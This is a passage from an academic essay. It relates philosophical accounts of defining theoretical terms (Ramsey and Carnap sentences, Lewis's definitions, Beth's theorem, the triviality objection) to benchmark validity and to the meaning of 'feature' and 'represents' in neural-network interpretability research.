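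Carnap wanted to keep the new words for use in reasoning. In 1958 he added a sentence, which philosophers now call the Carnap sentence, to connect the two versions of the theory:

> If some set satisfies the theory, then the set of soluble things does.
>
> ∃X T(X) → T(S)

The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence together are equivalent to the original theory. Carnap thought this divides the theory into a claim about the world and a convention about a word. On this division, the reduction sentence alone makes no claim about the world, which agrees with what he had held in 1936. Its Ramsey sentence is true by logic, because the set of things that dissolve always meets the condition.

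A theory can define its own terms without becoming true by definition. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, shows this with the word "atom". Suppose three assumptions define the word: that atoms are the smallest parts of matter separable by chemical means, that each element has its own species of atom, and that atoms of different species combine in simple whole-number ratios. Whether anything meets all three conditions is still an empirical question. If the smallest chemically separable parts of matter had combined in irregular proportions, there would have been no atoms.

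The division has its critics, however. Raatikainen (2020), in *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, argues that a Ramsey sentence can lose part of what the theory tells us. He develops an objection that goes back to Carl Hempel and Israel Scheffler, which a simple theory of measles can illustrate:

> Everyone with measles has a fever. Everyone with measles has a rash.

Its Ramsey sentence is "there is a set of people all of whom have a fever and a rash", which is true by logic because the empty set qualifies. But the theory is useful. A doctor who sees a child with a fever may suspect measles and look for a rash, and the result can count for or against the theory, whereas nothing can count against a logical truth. The "if" part of the Carnap sentence is also true by logic, so the Carnap sentence is equivalent to the theory of measles, and evidence against the theory is also evidence against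 what should have been a convention. A follower of Carnap could reply that the doctor already understands "measles" from other sources, and that a new word would have no meaning apart from the two sentences. This reply seems right for a newly invented word, but few scientific words depend on those two sentences alone for long.

### Partial interpretation

Carnap accepted that a theory usually has several realisations. He held that its laws interpret the new terms only partially and that later laws can make the interpretation more definite, as the law about substances did for "soluble". If there are several realisations, we need a rule for deciding which sentences are true. The encyclopedia describes one that Holger Andreas worked out from Carnap's ideas. A sentence is true if it is true on every realisation, false if it is false on every realisation, and indeterminate if it is true on some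 and false on others. With the reduction sentence as the only rule, this gives:

| Sentence | With {a} | With {a, c} | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is soluble | true | true | true |
| b is soluble | false | false | false |
| c is soluble | false | true | indeterminate |
| b and c are alike in solubility | true | false | indeterminate |
| c is soluble, or b and c are alike in solubility | true | true | true |

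In the last row, two indeterminate sentences combine into a true one. This is odd, and it means that a three-valued truth table could not reproduce the verdicts, but ordinary logic remains valid. "Either c is soluble or it is not" is true even though neither half is true. Adding the law about substances rules out {a, c}, so every sentence about solubility in this small world is then true or false.

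A theory that has no realisation does not restrict its new terms. If *a* and *b* are the same substance, for example, any set can be the extension of "soluble", and even "*a* is soluble" is indeterminate. This result is harsh, because physicists understand "force" even though classical mechanics fails for very fast and very small things. Andreas therefore proposed in 2018 ranking the possible interpretations and using those on which the laws hold in as many instances as possible.

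### Lewis's definitions

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis noted that philosophers are used to describing a theory as an implicit definition of its new terms, but he thought explicit definitions would be better. He assumed only that we already understand the old terms, whether or not they describe things we can observe. He also treated the new terms as names, so the name "solubility" would replace the predicate "soluble", and the old vocabulary would contain the phrase "x has the property y".

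Lewis replaced the Carnap sentence with three conventions:

If exactly one thing realises the theory, the new term names that thing. If nothing does, or if more than one thing does, the term names nothing.

Together they amount to an explicit definition, in which "the" has its usual meaning of "the one and only":

> Solubility is the property X such that T(X).

Force is defined as the first member of the only pair of quantities that satisfies the laws, and mass as the second. Neither definition contains the other term, so the definitions are not circular. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, consider this the important advance, and they illustrate it with words for mental states. Someone who believes that it is raining will pick up an umbrella before going out, but only if they also want to stay dry. We can't explain the belief without mentioning the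 desire, but we can define both at once by how they relate to each other and to behaviour.

Such a definition also leaves room to discover what the realisation is. Suppose pain is the one state with certain causes and effects, and physiologists find that the firing of certain nerve fibres has exactly those causes and effects. It follows that pain is the firing of those fibres. Butterfield and Gomes stress that this identity is the conclusion of an argument, not a further hypothesis or convention.

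Lewis and Carnap disagree about the three objects as long as the reduction sentence is the only rule. "Solubility" then has two realisations, so for Lewis it names nothing. Papineau prefers to count simple sentences containing empty names as false, which makes "a has solubility" false even though *a* dissolved. Carnap's approach makes it true, which seems the better result for a word whose users know that their rules are incomplete. Lewis later relaxed the requirement that a term have only one realisation. According to Raatikainen, he suggested in 1984 that a term with several realisations refers indeterminately, and in 1994 that it is ambiguous.

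Bealer (1978) raised a more technical objection to Lewis's definitions. He distinguishes explicit definitions from functional ones, which define terms by how they work together in a theory. According to the encyclopedia, he argued that Lewis's definitions are not properly either. Balcarras (2026), in *Defining theoretical terms*, gives a qualified defence of Lewis, including his demand that a true theory have exactly one realisation, but would change the logic. Lewis used a free logic, which allows names for things that do not exist, and in the version he chose every identity between two empty names is true. That would make "phlogiston is caloric" true, although chemists once used "phlogiston" for a substance released in burning and "caloric" for a fluid of heat. Balcarras thinks a weaker free logic would serve Lewis better, and offers ordinary second-order logic, which has variables for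 properties as well as things, as an alternative.

A more serious difficulty for working scientists is that theories change. If "electron" means "the thing that satisfies the whole description", and one part of the description turns out to be false, then the word never referred to anything. But most people would say that Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr were talking about the same particles, even though they described electrons differently. We could include only some of the assumptions in the definition, but nothing in scientific practice marks which ones. Papineau agrees that such definitions are imprecise but argues that this is usually harmless, because different choices of defining assumptions normally pick out the same thing.

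Papineau admits exceptions, one of which involves neural networks. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if the mind works like a connectionist network, an early kind of neural network, then no state in it has the internal causal structure that people take beliefs to have, and so there are no beliefs. Their conclusion follows only if that structure is part of the definition of "belief". Papineau thinks the word isn't precise enough to settle this.

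### Beth's theorem

Whether a network specification really differs from a definition depends partly on how much it leaves open. By Beth's theorem, if a first-order theory (one without variables for sets or properties) always leaves exactly one choice for a new term, it implies an explicit definition of that term in the old ones. Van Benthem (2025) states the condition in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*. If the theory is true in two situations that contain the same things, and the old terms apply to those things in the same way in both, then the new term must also apply to the same things in both.

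The condition concerns every situation in which the theory is true, not only the actual one. In the world of three objects, the reduction sentence and the law leave only {a}, but they would not do so everywhere. Add an object *d*, made of a substance that nobody has ever put in water, and there are again two realisations, {a} and {a, d}. So these two statements do not meet Beth's condition. They do once we add a third:

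> Everything is the same substance as something that someone puts in water.

The theory now implies a definition:

> x is soluble if and only if x is the same substance as something that someone puts in water and that dissolves.

To see why, suppose that x is soluble. The new statement implies that x is the same substance as some y that someone puts in water. The law implies that y is soluble too, so y dissolves by the reduction sentence. The converse has an equally short proof. This sentence was wrong about newly made compounds as a definition of the ordinary word, but it is correct here because the new statement implies that every substance is tested.

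In first-order theories, then, any network that fixes a term completely also provides a definition of it. A network differs from a definition only to the extent that it leaves something open, as Carnap's partial interpretations do. Van Benthem compares Beth's condition with supervenience. Mental states supervene on physical states, for example, if no two situations can be physically alike and mentally different. Supervenience is attractive partly because it seems to connect the mental with the physical without defining one in terms of the other. Beth's theorem suggests that this is harder than it looks, at least when the connection can be stated in a first-order theory.

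Lewis's definitions do not need Beth's theorem, because they have variables for properties. If a theory has exactly one realisation, we can always define a soluble thing as a member of the set that satisfies the theory. Beth proved that a first-order theory which meets his condition also has a definition without variables for sets. Lewis requires less than Beth in another way, since the theory needs a single realisation only in the actual world. The set {a} is enough for him even if other possible worlds contain untested substances.

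### The triviality objection

A set, as logicians use the word, need not have anything that unites its members. This makes it dangerously easy for a Ramsey sentence to be true. In 1928 Max Newman raised the problem against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Take a small theory of particles:

> There are electrons and protons. Every electron attracts every proton, and no electron attracts an electron.

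If we replace all its terms by variables, we get:

> There are two non-empty sets X and Y and a relation Z such that every member of X has Z to every member of Y, and no member of X has Z to a member of X.

Any two things, such as a fork and a spoon, are enough to make this true. Let X contain only the fork and Y only the spoon, and let Z hold only between the fork and the spoon. The claim seemed to be about particles, but it means only that there are at least two things. In 1980 Hilary Putnam used results from model theory to argue more generally that nearly any theory is true on some interpretation of its terms, provided there are enough things in the world.

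Ramsey, Carnap and Lewis kept the old terms, which helps, but William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed in 1985 that a version of the problem remains. Suppose "fever" is an old word, "microbe" and "infect" are new, and the theory is "someone has a fever if and only if a microbe infects them". The Ramsey sentence is true as long as at least one thing exists, even if there are no microbes, because we can let the Eiffel Tower be the only "microbe" and let it "infect" exactly the people who have a fever. Raatikainen states the general result that if a theory has no false consequences in the old vocabulary, then its Ramsey sentence is almost trivially true, given a large enough domain. The Ramsey sentence adds nothing to the truths in the old vocabulary except, sometimes, a condition on how many things there are.

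Lewis's requirement of exactly one realisation makes matters worse, because Big Ben would do as well as the Eiffel Tower. There are then at least two realisations, so "microbe" names nothing, even if the original theory of microbes is true. (The success of distributed alignment search in untrained networks may be a similar effect.)

Lewis replied in 1984 that a word can refer only to natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. A set of pairs that links the Eiffel Tower with all the feverish people in the world does not mark any similarity. Gerhard Schurz made a related proposal in 2005. He observed that measurements fix a quantity such as temperature only for objects that someone has measured, however indirectly. If the variables in a Ramsey sentence range only over natural kinds, the requirement of exactly one realisation becomes plausible again. In the world of three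 objects, this restriction has the same effect as the law about substances. If *a* is a piece of sugar and *c* is a chip of stone, then {a, c} is not a natural kind, and only {a} is left.

Raatikainen doubts that the restriction helps. He argues that "natural" is itself a theoretical word, so it too should be replaced by a variable. The condition "X is natural" then becomes "X belongs to some collection of properties", which is true of every property. One could instead keep "natural" as a word we already understand, but he thinks that our grasp of it isn't clear enough, and that keeping it fits badly with the idea that theoretical words get their meaning from a theory. A defender could answer that the restriction limits which interpretations of the theory are candidates and isn't itself a sentence of the theory, so there is no word to replace. This answer seems correct, but it doesn't tell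 us how to find out which properties are natural.

Raatikainen also does not think Lewis can fall back on his later view that some terms refer indeterminately. Lewis had in mind moderate cases, in which the rival interpretations have much in common, but the Eiffel Tower and a bacterium have little in common.

A more practical defence is to keep more words in the old vocabulary. Papineau also restricts the candidates to natural properties, but he adds that the words we already understand must include some for physical connections, such as "causes". Suppose the theory of fever is "there are tiny living things that cause fevers", and we already understand "living" and "cause". The Eiffel Tower isn't alive and doesn't cause fevers, so it can't make the theory true. The force of the triviality objection against a network specification therefore depends on which words its author keeps in the old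 vocabulary, and anyone who offers such a specification ought to list them.

### Nomological networks in psychology

Psychologists have used network specifications since 1955, when Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the nomological network. They wanted to know when a test measures a construct, an attribute such as reasoning ability that nobody can observe directly. They specified the construct by its place in a network of laws and correlations that connect it with other constructs and with observable behaviour. Researchers then check whether test scores correlate with other measurements as the network predicts. If they do, the test has construct validity.

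Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should validate benchmarks for language models in this way. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to attribute reasoning, theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think) or even morality to a model. People who read that a model reasons well will expect the same of it as of a person who reasons well, including success at tasks outside the benchmark. A high score alone doesn't justify that expectation.

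Freiesleben considers two rival accounts of validity. For Denny Borsboom, a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben finds this hard to defend for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning and not just behave as if it did. Interpretability research could in principle help by finding the parts of a model that produce the behaviour, but he judges that its results so far mostly concern narrow matters such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. For Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. This avoids the question of whether the construct exists, but in his view it gives little guidance on what "reasoning" means.

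He proposes that researchers write down the network before they build the benchmark. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. The lowest level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or drawing the conclusion of a syllogism. The middle level consists of broad capabilities, such as reasoning and working memory, which the theory treats as weighted combinations of tasks. The top level is a general factor that accounts for the correlations between the capabilities. Because reasoning combines several tasks, a benchmark that contained only number sequences would not measure it, however hard the sequences were.

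Borsboom objects that few psychological terms, if any, have a network that identifies them unambiguously. In effect he demands a single realisation, as Lewis did in 1970, but someone who shares Carnap's view could accept several. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are sparse because it is difficult to give the same people many different tests, whereas we can easily give one model as many as we like. More tests should narrow the choice, but they would not distinguish two capabilities that have the same correlations with everything else, since exchanging their names would leave the network just as true, as exchanging "acidic" and "alkaline" would.

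The human theory may also be false of language models. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning might relate differently to a model's other capabilities, but he thinks that starting from the human network keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to the ordinary one. Suppose that, across many models, scores on reasoning tasks were unrelated to scores on working memory. Researchers could conclude that the tasks do not measure reasoning in these models, or they could revise the network and keep the word "reasoning". If they kept the word, the fact that a model reasons well would no longer be a reason to expect it to have a good working memory.

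## "Feature" and "represents": the general terms of interpretability

Physicists can explain what "force" means by pointing to Newton's laws, and psychologists have at least proposed a network of constraints for "reasoning". Interpretability researchers have no comparable theory for "feature" and "represents", although they use one of these words in nearly all their findings. Most people who have thought about "represents" agree that it means more than "correlates with", but they disagree about how much more.

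### Three definitions of "feature"

The best-known attempt to define a feature is in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They started from neurons, the units of a network that each contribute one number to an activation. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to just one kind of thing, such as a curve that faces left, and the word "feature" had to cover all such things. Elhage and colleagues could not find a single definition they were confident about, so they considered three.

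One option is to call any function of the input a feature. This explicit definition is clear, but it excludes nothing. A picture of ten pixels, each black or white, can take 1,024 forms, and each of the 2^1024 ways to divide these forms into a "yes" group and a "no" group would be a feature. Elhage and colleagues object that cat and car are features, whereas cat plus car and cat minus car look like mixtures of features. They add that the same features form reliably in different models.

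Arithmetic alone doesn't determine which are the mixtures, though. If u is cat plus car and v is cat minus car, then cat is half of u + v and car is half of u − v, so someone who began with u and v could call cat and car the mixtures. To justify preferring cat and car, we need something like Lewis's distinction between natural properties and the rest.

Another option is to define features as only those properties that people can understand. But AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has understood yet. Under this definition, the structure would become a feature when someone understood it, even if the network hadn't changed. The definition of solubility that made a new compound insoluble until somebody tested it had the same problem.

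Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature is a property of the input for which a large enough network would reliably have its own neuron. The definition specifies "large enough" because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In their simplest demonstration, a network has to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were dense (often present together), the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, when each feature was usually absent, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Five directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others, which is called interference. The network can tolerate this because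 rare features seldom occur together. Superposition would explain why many real neurons respond to several unrelated things. The hope is that a larger network would give each of these things a separate neuron.

One way to spell out the definition is this:

> P is a feature if and only if there is a size N such that any trained network larger than N would have a neuron that represents P.

"Toy Models of Superposition" defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. Under this definition, the claim that a property P is a feature is about networks that mostly do not exist, so experiments can neither confirm nor refute it. If nobody finds a neuron for P, the networks may have been too small, and even if every network so far has one, a larger network might lack it. Curve detectors appear in all sufficiently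 sophisticated vision models, but they are a good candidate for a feature only because we assume that the pattern will continue. We also can't say how large is large enough without saying which properties ought to have neurons, and the paper calls its own definition "slightly circular".

A further difficulty is that the neurons in some layers, including the main stream of activations in a language model, can be changed without changing the network's outputs. One can multiply every activation by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that follow. One version of the network could then have a neuron for cat, and the other a neuron for cat plus car. Elhage and colleagues accept that asking what a neuron means makes sense only where the network's design singles out individual neurons, for example by applying a non-linear function to each separately. Elsewhere, they look for directions.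 Their experiments avoid all these difficulties because the researchers generated the input data and so decided what the features were.

### Latents and the size of the dictionary

Nobody can train an arbitrarily large network to see which neurons it has. Sparse autoencoders looked like a substitute, and in practice researchers began to treat their latents as the features. For this to work as a definition, the latents should not depend much on the researcher's choices about the autoencoder.

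A small example shows why they might. Suppose a model reads sentences in French or English about food or weather, and its activation has one number for each of these four properties, in that order. A French sentence about food has the activation (1, 0, 1, 0). Two dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly:

| Dictionary | Latents | Latents active for a French sentence about food |
|---|---|---|
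| By property | (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| By combination | (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Training rewards an autoencoder for using few latents at a time, so it favours latents for combinations of a language and a topic over separate latents for each. Ten languages and fifty topics make 60 properties but 500 combinations, so a dictionary with 100 entries is too small to hold every combination, and 500 are needed. A dictionary with an entry for every training sentence would use the fewest latents at a time, but we would learn nothing from it.

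Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used two techniques to test whether autoencoders find a unique and complete list of atomic features. The first, stitching, adds latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the smaller autoencoder has a latent for French but none for food, it rebuilds the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) as (1, 0, 0, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a food latent reduces the error to 0, so that latent contains new information. Adding a second French latent would instead produce (2, 0, 0, 0) and raise the error to 2, but the new latent could replace the old one without changing the error. Leask found both kinds of latent in the larger autoencoders, and the ones with new information showed that the smaller autoencoders were incomplete.

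The other technique trains a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first. If the first contains the combination (1, 0, 1, 0), the second can break it down into French plus food. Leask found that latents in large autoencoders often decompose into latents from a smaller one. So the small dictionaries are incomplete, and enlarging them introduces compounds. Another method might still find a canonical list, and the paper recommends either looking for such a method or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. But these results mean that "the features of this model" can't simply mean "the latents of its autoencoder". The first phrase would name nothing under Lewis's original conventions, because more than one dictionary fits the description.

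Size isn't the only choice that matters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research, list instability across seeds among the failure modes of autoencoders. (A seed fixes the random numbers from which training starts.) They also warn that many of the features autoencoders extract may be illusory or have no causal effect. Among the work they cite for this is a study by Heap and colleagues, who found that autoencoders yield interpretable-looking latents even on transformers with random weights. (The transformer is the standard design for language models.)

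That result is possible because a network with random weights still turns different texts into different activations. All sentences with the word "Paris" share part of their input, and a scrambled version of that part can survive several layers. A latent that is active on just those sentences will look like a Paris latent to anyone who reads the examples, although the network has learned nothing about Paris. An intelligible set of examples is therefore weak evidence that training produced a feature. Comparing the network with an untrained copy would be a fairer test.

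### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of the interest in a complete list of features comes from its possible use for safety. If everything a network computes could be described in terms of directions, each with one simple meaning, researchers could list the directions and check whether any were dangerous. Critics call this assumption the strong feature hypothesis. It is much stronger than the claim that networks represent some properties as directions, which many good examples support. The third definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* seems to presuppose the hypothesis, at least for large networks, since it assumes that there are separate properties that would each get their own neuron.

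One problem is that the word "simple" is unclear. "Dog" seems simple, but "greyhound" may be simpler, or "dog" may be a compound of all the breeds. Another problem is that some parts of a calculation have no meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter's value is not a property of the text or picture the program receives. If a network contained such a counter, a researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate it would probably find it uninterpretable. To understand it, the researcher would have to know what the rest of the network does with it.

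The more basic objection is that a system can act on something without having any part that stands for it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls tacit representation. If a chess program ranks one move above another after searching through many continuations, some part of it must record the ranking, but there may be no part that stands for the reason. Some of what a system does has to be tacit. If a program finds legal moves by using an internal picture of the board, something still has to find the legal moves in that picture, and this can't always be done by using a further picture. A list of directions, however long, could therefore omit the goals or plans that matter most for safety. We don't know how much of what language models do is tacit, so this objection gives us reason to doubt that a list would be complete, but it doesn't show that looking for directions is useless.

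One could also stop looking for a single notion of feature. We can describe the network that reads French and English in three ways: by two variables (language and topic), by four cases (one for each combination), or by a list with one entry for each sentence. All three descriptions can be true, and they have different uses. Someone who wants to test the network can take a few sentences from each of the four cases instead of trying every sentence. Someone who wants to know what birth date a model gives for Marie Curie may need an entry for that one fact, because the model probably memorised it. Only the description by variables predicts what would happen if an intervention changed the language but not the topic. So we can't say how many features the network has until we say what we want the features for.

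### Predictive and causally relevant

Barez and colleagues try to define "feature" in a way that covers most current practice. They first define a concept as a distinct unit of information that one can recognise in different contexts. The word "bank", for example, can express two concepts, a financial institution and the side of a river. People need not have a name for a concept. A feature is a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction, whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of the concept.

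All three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* are about properties of the input, which are contents. The survey defines a vehicle, so the two can't really compete. (The survey is not entirely consistent either, since it also says that features correspond to human-interpretable concepts.)

Requiring causal relevance improves on defining features as latents. In the survey's example, a neuron that is highly active at the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise counts as a neuron for blue only if changing it also shifts the model's outputs towards or away from things to do with blue. A latent from a random network would fail this test. Changing it would alter the output, but a network that produces gibberish has no behaviour to do with, say, Paris. The definition sets no threshold for how predictive the structure must be or how large its effect must be. More than one structure may also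 meet the definition for the same concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that other structures may also represent refusal.

Elhage and colleagues would not be troubled by these gaps, because they thought it important not to settle on a definition too early. Carnap defended the openness of reduction sentences in much the same way. Papineau defends vague definitions on the grounds that the different ways of making them precise usually pick out the same thing. This defence works less well for "feature", as the two dictionaries show. Whether a definition is needed depends on the claim. We can understand "Increasing this direction makes the model write about bridges" without defining "feature", but "We have found 90% of the model's features" is meaningless until the term is defined.

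### Two conditions and a loophole

"Causally relevant to the expression of a concept" already goes some way towards "represents". Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gets there from what concepts do for people. Someone who has the concept of a metro can tell which railways are metros. A child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. So a part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

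Coactivation means that a part of the network is active when the model receives instances of the concept. Functional role means that removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's effect on the model's predictions.

The variable m in Newton's law of gravitation represents mass in this sense, because increasing m increases the predicted pull. A researcher can test for coactivation by recording the part's activity on many inputs, but has to intervene to test for the functional role. Freiesleben uses these conditions to argue against the idea that individual units represent human concepts. He finds that such units often coactivate only weakly with the concept and don't share its functional role.

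Taken literally, the conditions are too easy for larger parts of a network to meet. The last layer is active whenever the network adds two numbers, and removing it stops the network from adding. The same is true of everything else the network does, so the last layer would represent addition, mass, metros and every other concept the network has learned. The conditions should also require that the part have more to do with this concept than with others.

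### Harding's three tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, supplies such a requirement. One of her examples is BERT, a 2018 language model, further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that this is because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Harding divides the network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns the sentence into an activation, and a downstream part, which turns the activation into an answer. Her criteria for the activations at that layer to represent a property are that they carry information about it, that the network uses this information for its task, and that an activation can misrepresent the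 property. She regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

A probe can establish the first. Let Z be the property, h the activation, and L the probe's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. The information that h carries about Z is the uncertainty about Z, written H(Z), minus the uncertainty that remains once we know h. The probe's loss is never smaller, on average, than this remaining uncertainty, so:

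> I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L

If half the words in question are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.15 bits, so the activation carries at least about 0.85 bits of information about the part of speech. A bad probe gives a low bound, but the information may still be there in a form that the probe can't read. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that a property is absent, although people often assume it does, as *Probing Classifiers* notes.

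A probe cannot show that the network uses the information. In the example of the toy probe along (2, −2), the later layers might use only the sum of the two numbers in an activation. The sums are 4 and 8 for the true sentences, (3, 1) and (5, 3), and also for the false ones, (1, 3) and (3, 5), so nothing after this layer could depend on which sentences are true. An intervention would reveal this, because removing the direction turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), which still sums to 4, so the output does not change.

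Harding's test for use is an intervention of this kind. The researcher changes the activation so that probes for Z give less confident predictions, for example by lowering the probability they assign to "noun" from 90% to 50%, and checks whether the network does worse at its task. Nobody knows how the downstream part of the network processes the activation, so Harding requires the change to affect every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for that part. If the downstream part is linear, for example, only linear probes qualify.

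The intervention must also leave other information intact. In "The man with the children [MASK] at us", BERT must fill the gap with "waves" or "wave". Suppose a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT then rates the two verbs about equally. This doesn't prove that BERT used that information, because the same change might have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject. Harding therefore adds a control condition requiring probes for all other properties to give roughly the same predictions as before. This closes the loophole in Freiesleben's conditions by ruling out removal of the last layer, which destroys the information about those other properties too.

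However, no intervention can meet the control condition if "all" other properties includes every function of the input. For example, let Z be "is a noun" and let Y be "is a noun in a sentence of fewer than 100 words". These almost coincide for ordinary sentences, so any change that makes probes for Z uncertain does the same to probes for Y. Harding's test would then be one that nothing can undergo, like Carnap's example of light at 400,000 km per second. Harding says that the condition is demanding and that experimenters will have to relax it. To do so, they must choose which other properties to protect, which requires at least a rough idea of which properties are features, so on this account "represents" is only as definite as "feature".

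To test whether a network misrepresents something, we can shift an activation towards the correct representation and see whether the output improves. For example, if BERT represents the noun "waltzes" as a verb, then shifting the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, with everything else unchanged, should help BERT to accept the sentence. If it does, we have some reason to think that BERT misrepresented the word. A probe that classifies "waltzes" as a verb isn't enough evidence, because the probe itself could be wrong.

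### Maps of Toronto

According to Yetman, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour that concerns the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. These four conditions may not all be necessary. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets, which a driver can exploit. Someone who only uses the map to mop up milk isn't exploiting that information. The map also carries information about the ink that the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the driver does concerns ink.

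This list deliberately omits misrepresentation. Harding includes it because misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure, as representation explains success. Yetman replies that a driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably fail, and that a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else works well for a driver who stays on them. The highway map is a difficulty for Harding's test because correcting the side streets would not improve the driver's performance. She could answer that, for the task of driving on highways, the map doesn't represent the side streets at all, because the driver never uses that part.

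This answer depends on relating representation to a task, and Yetman rejects that too. If a driver has a map of Toronto, that should help to explain every trip across the city, not just one. But the condition of robust behaviour makes representation depend on tasks again. BERT sometimes judges whether one sentence follows from another by checking whether the words overlap, which works on common test sets but fails on sets designed to defeat it. Yetman accepts that whether this behaviour is robust depends on the task and the range of inputs that we want to explain. Yetman's account then differs from Harding's mostly in breadth, since it relates representation to a family of situations rather than to a single task.

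| Condition | Who asks for it | What bears on it | Is a probe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation carries information about the property | Harding, Yetman; Freiesleben as coactivation | a probe, or a record of activity | yes, if it succeeds |
| The network could exploit the information | Yetman | a small probe, or an intervention | no |
| The information or the part affects what the network does | all three | an intervention | no |
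| The behaviour is robust | Yetman | unfamiliar inputs, with interventions | no |
| The activation can be wrong | Harding | a correction that improves the output | no |

On the second row, Yetman is more optimistic about probes, arguing that if a small linear probe can read some information, a large network can surely exploit it, just as an adult can follow any trail of clues that a child can. But a trained network's weights are fixed, so the network that uses only the sum of two numbers can't exploit the direction (2, −2), even if a probe can read it easily.

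### A network that plays Othello

Yetman's main example of a network that meets all four conditions is Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained it on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello, which listed the moves but didn't describe the board or the rules. The network proposed legal moves 99.99% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they retrained it without a quarter of the possible game tree and tested it on ordinary games, where it still achieved 99.98%. This is good evidence of robust behaviour, but it can't show how the network produces its moves. Similarly, a driver who picks up the children by a new route might have a map, or might always turn right and happen to get there.

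Nanda and colleagues successfully trained a linear probe to read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, held by the player about to move, or held by the opponent. Then they added a vector at each layer to flip a single square from "yours" to "mine" or back, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance, which almost any damage could cause, because the new predictions were right for a position that had never occurred in the game.

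A negative result would have been harder to interpret. A network may have two routes to the same output, so that removing either one alone makes no difference. Similarly, if a grease fire and a lightning strike were each enough to burn down a house, preventing one would not have saved it. Yetman points out that researchers can at least rerun the network on the same input, removing one part or the other each time. To uncover a redundant pair, they would also have to remove both at once.

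Even Othello-GPT doesn't always rely on its information about the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the network often computes its next move before computing the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. Erasing the information about the board in those cases might leave the move unchanged. If it did, the network would not be using that information for those inputs by Harding's test, even though the probe could read the position just as accurately.

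## Words beginning with S, king and queen: concepts given by examples

The easiest way to say which concept a network is supposed to represent is to give examples. Anyone can make a list of words that begin with S and another of words that don't, and then look for a latent that is active on the first list and silent on the second. (Researchers say that a latent "fires" when it is active.)

### Precision and recall

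Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An explicit definition by examples might be:

> A latent stands for "begins with S" if and only if it fires on exactly the tokens that begin with S.

Suppose a text contains 100 tokens that begin with S and 1,000 that don't, and a latent fires on 90 of the S-tokens and 5 of the others. Its recall, the share of S-tokens on which it fires, is 90/100 = 0.90. Its precision, the share of its firings that are on S-tokens, is 90/95 ≈ 0.947. By the definition, this latent does not stand for "begins with S", and hardly any real latent would.

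Researchers therefore settle for a threshold, often on the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. In this example, the F1 score is 0.923. The threshold can be low. *Tree SAE* (2026), which tests a new kind of autoencoder, counts a latent as representing a first letter if its F1 score is above 0.4. A latent that fired on only 26 of the 100 S-tokens, and on no other tokens, would meet this threshold.

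These scores also depend on the text. In another text with 10 S-tokens and 10,000 others, the latent would have 9 hits and 50 false alarms if its error rates stayed the same. Its precision would fall to 0.15, although the network had not changed.

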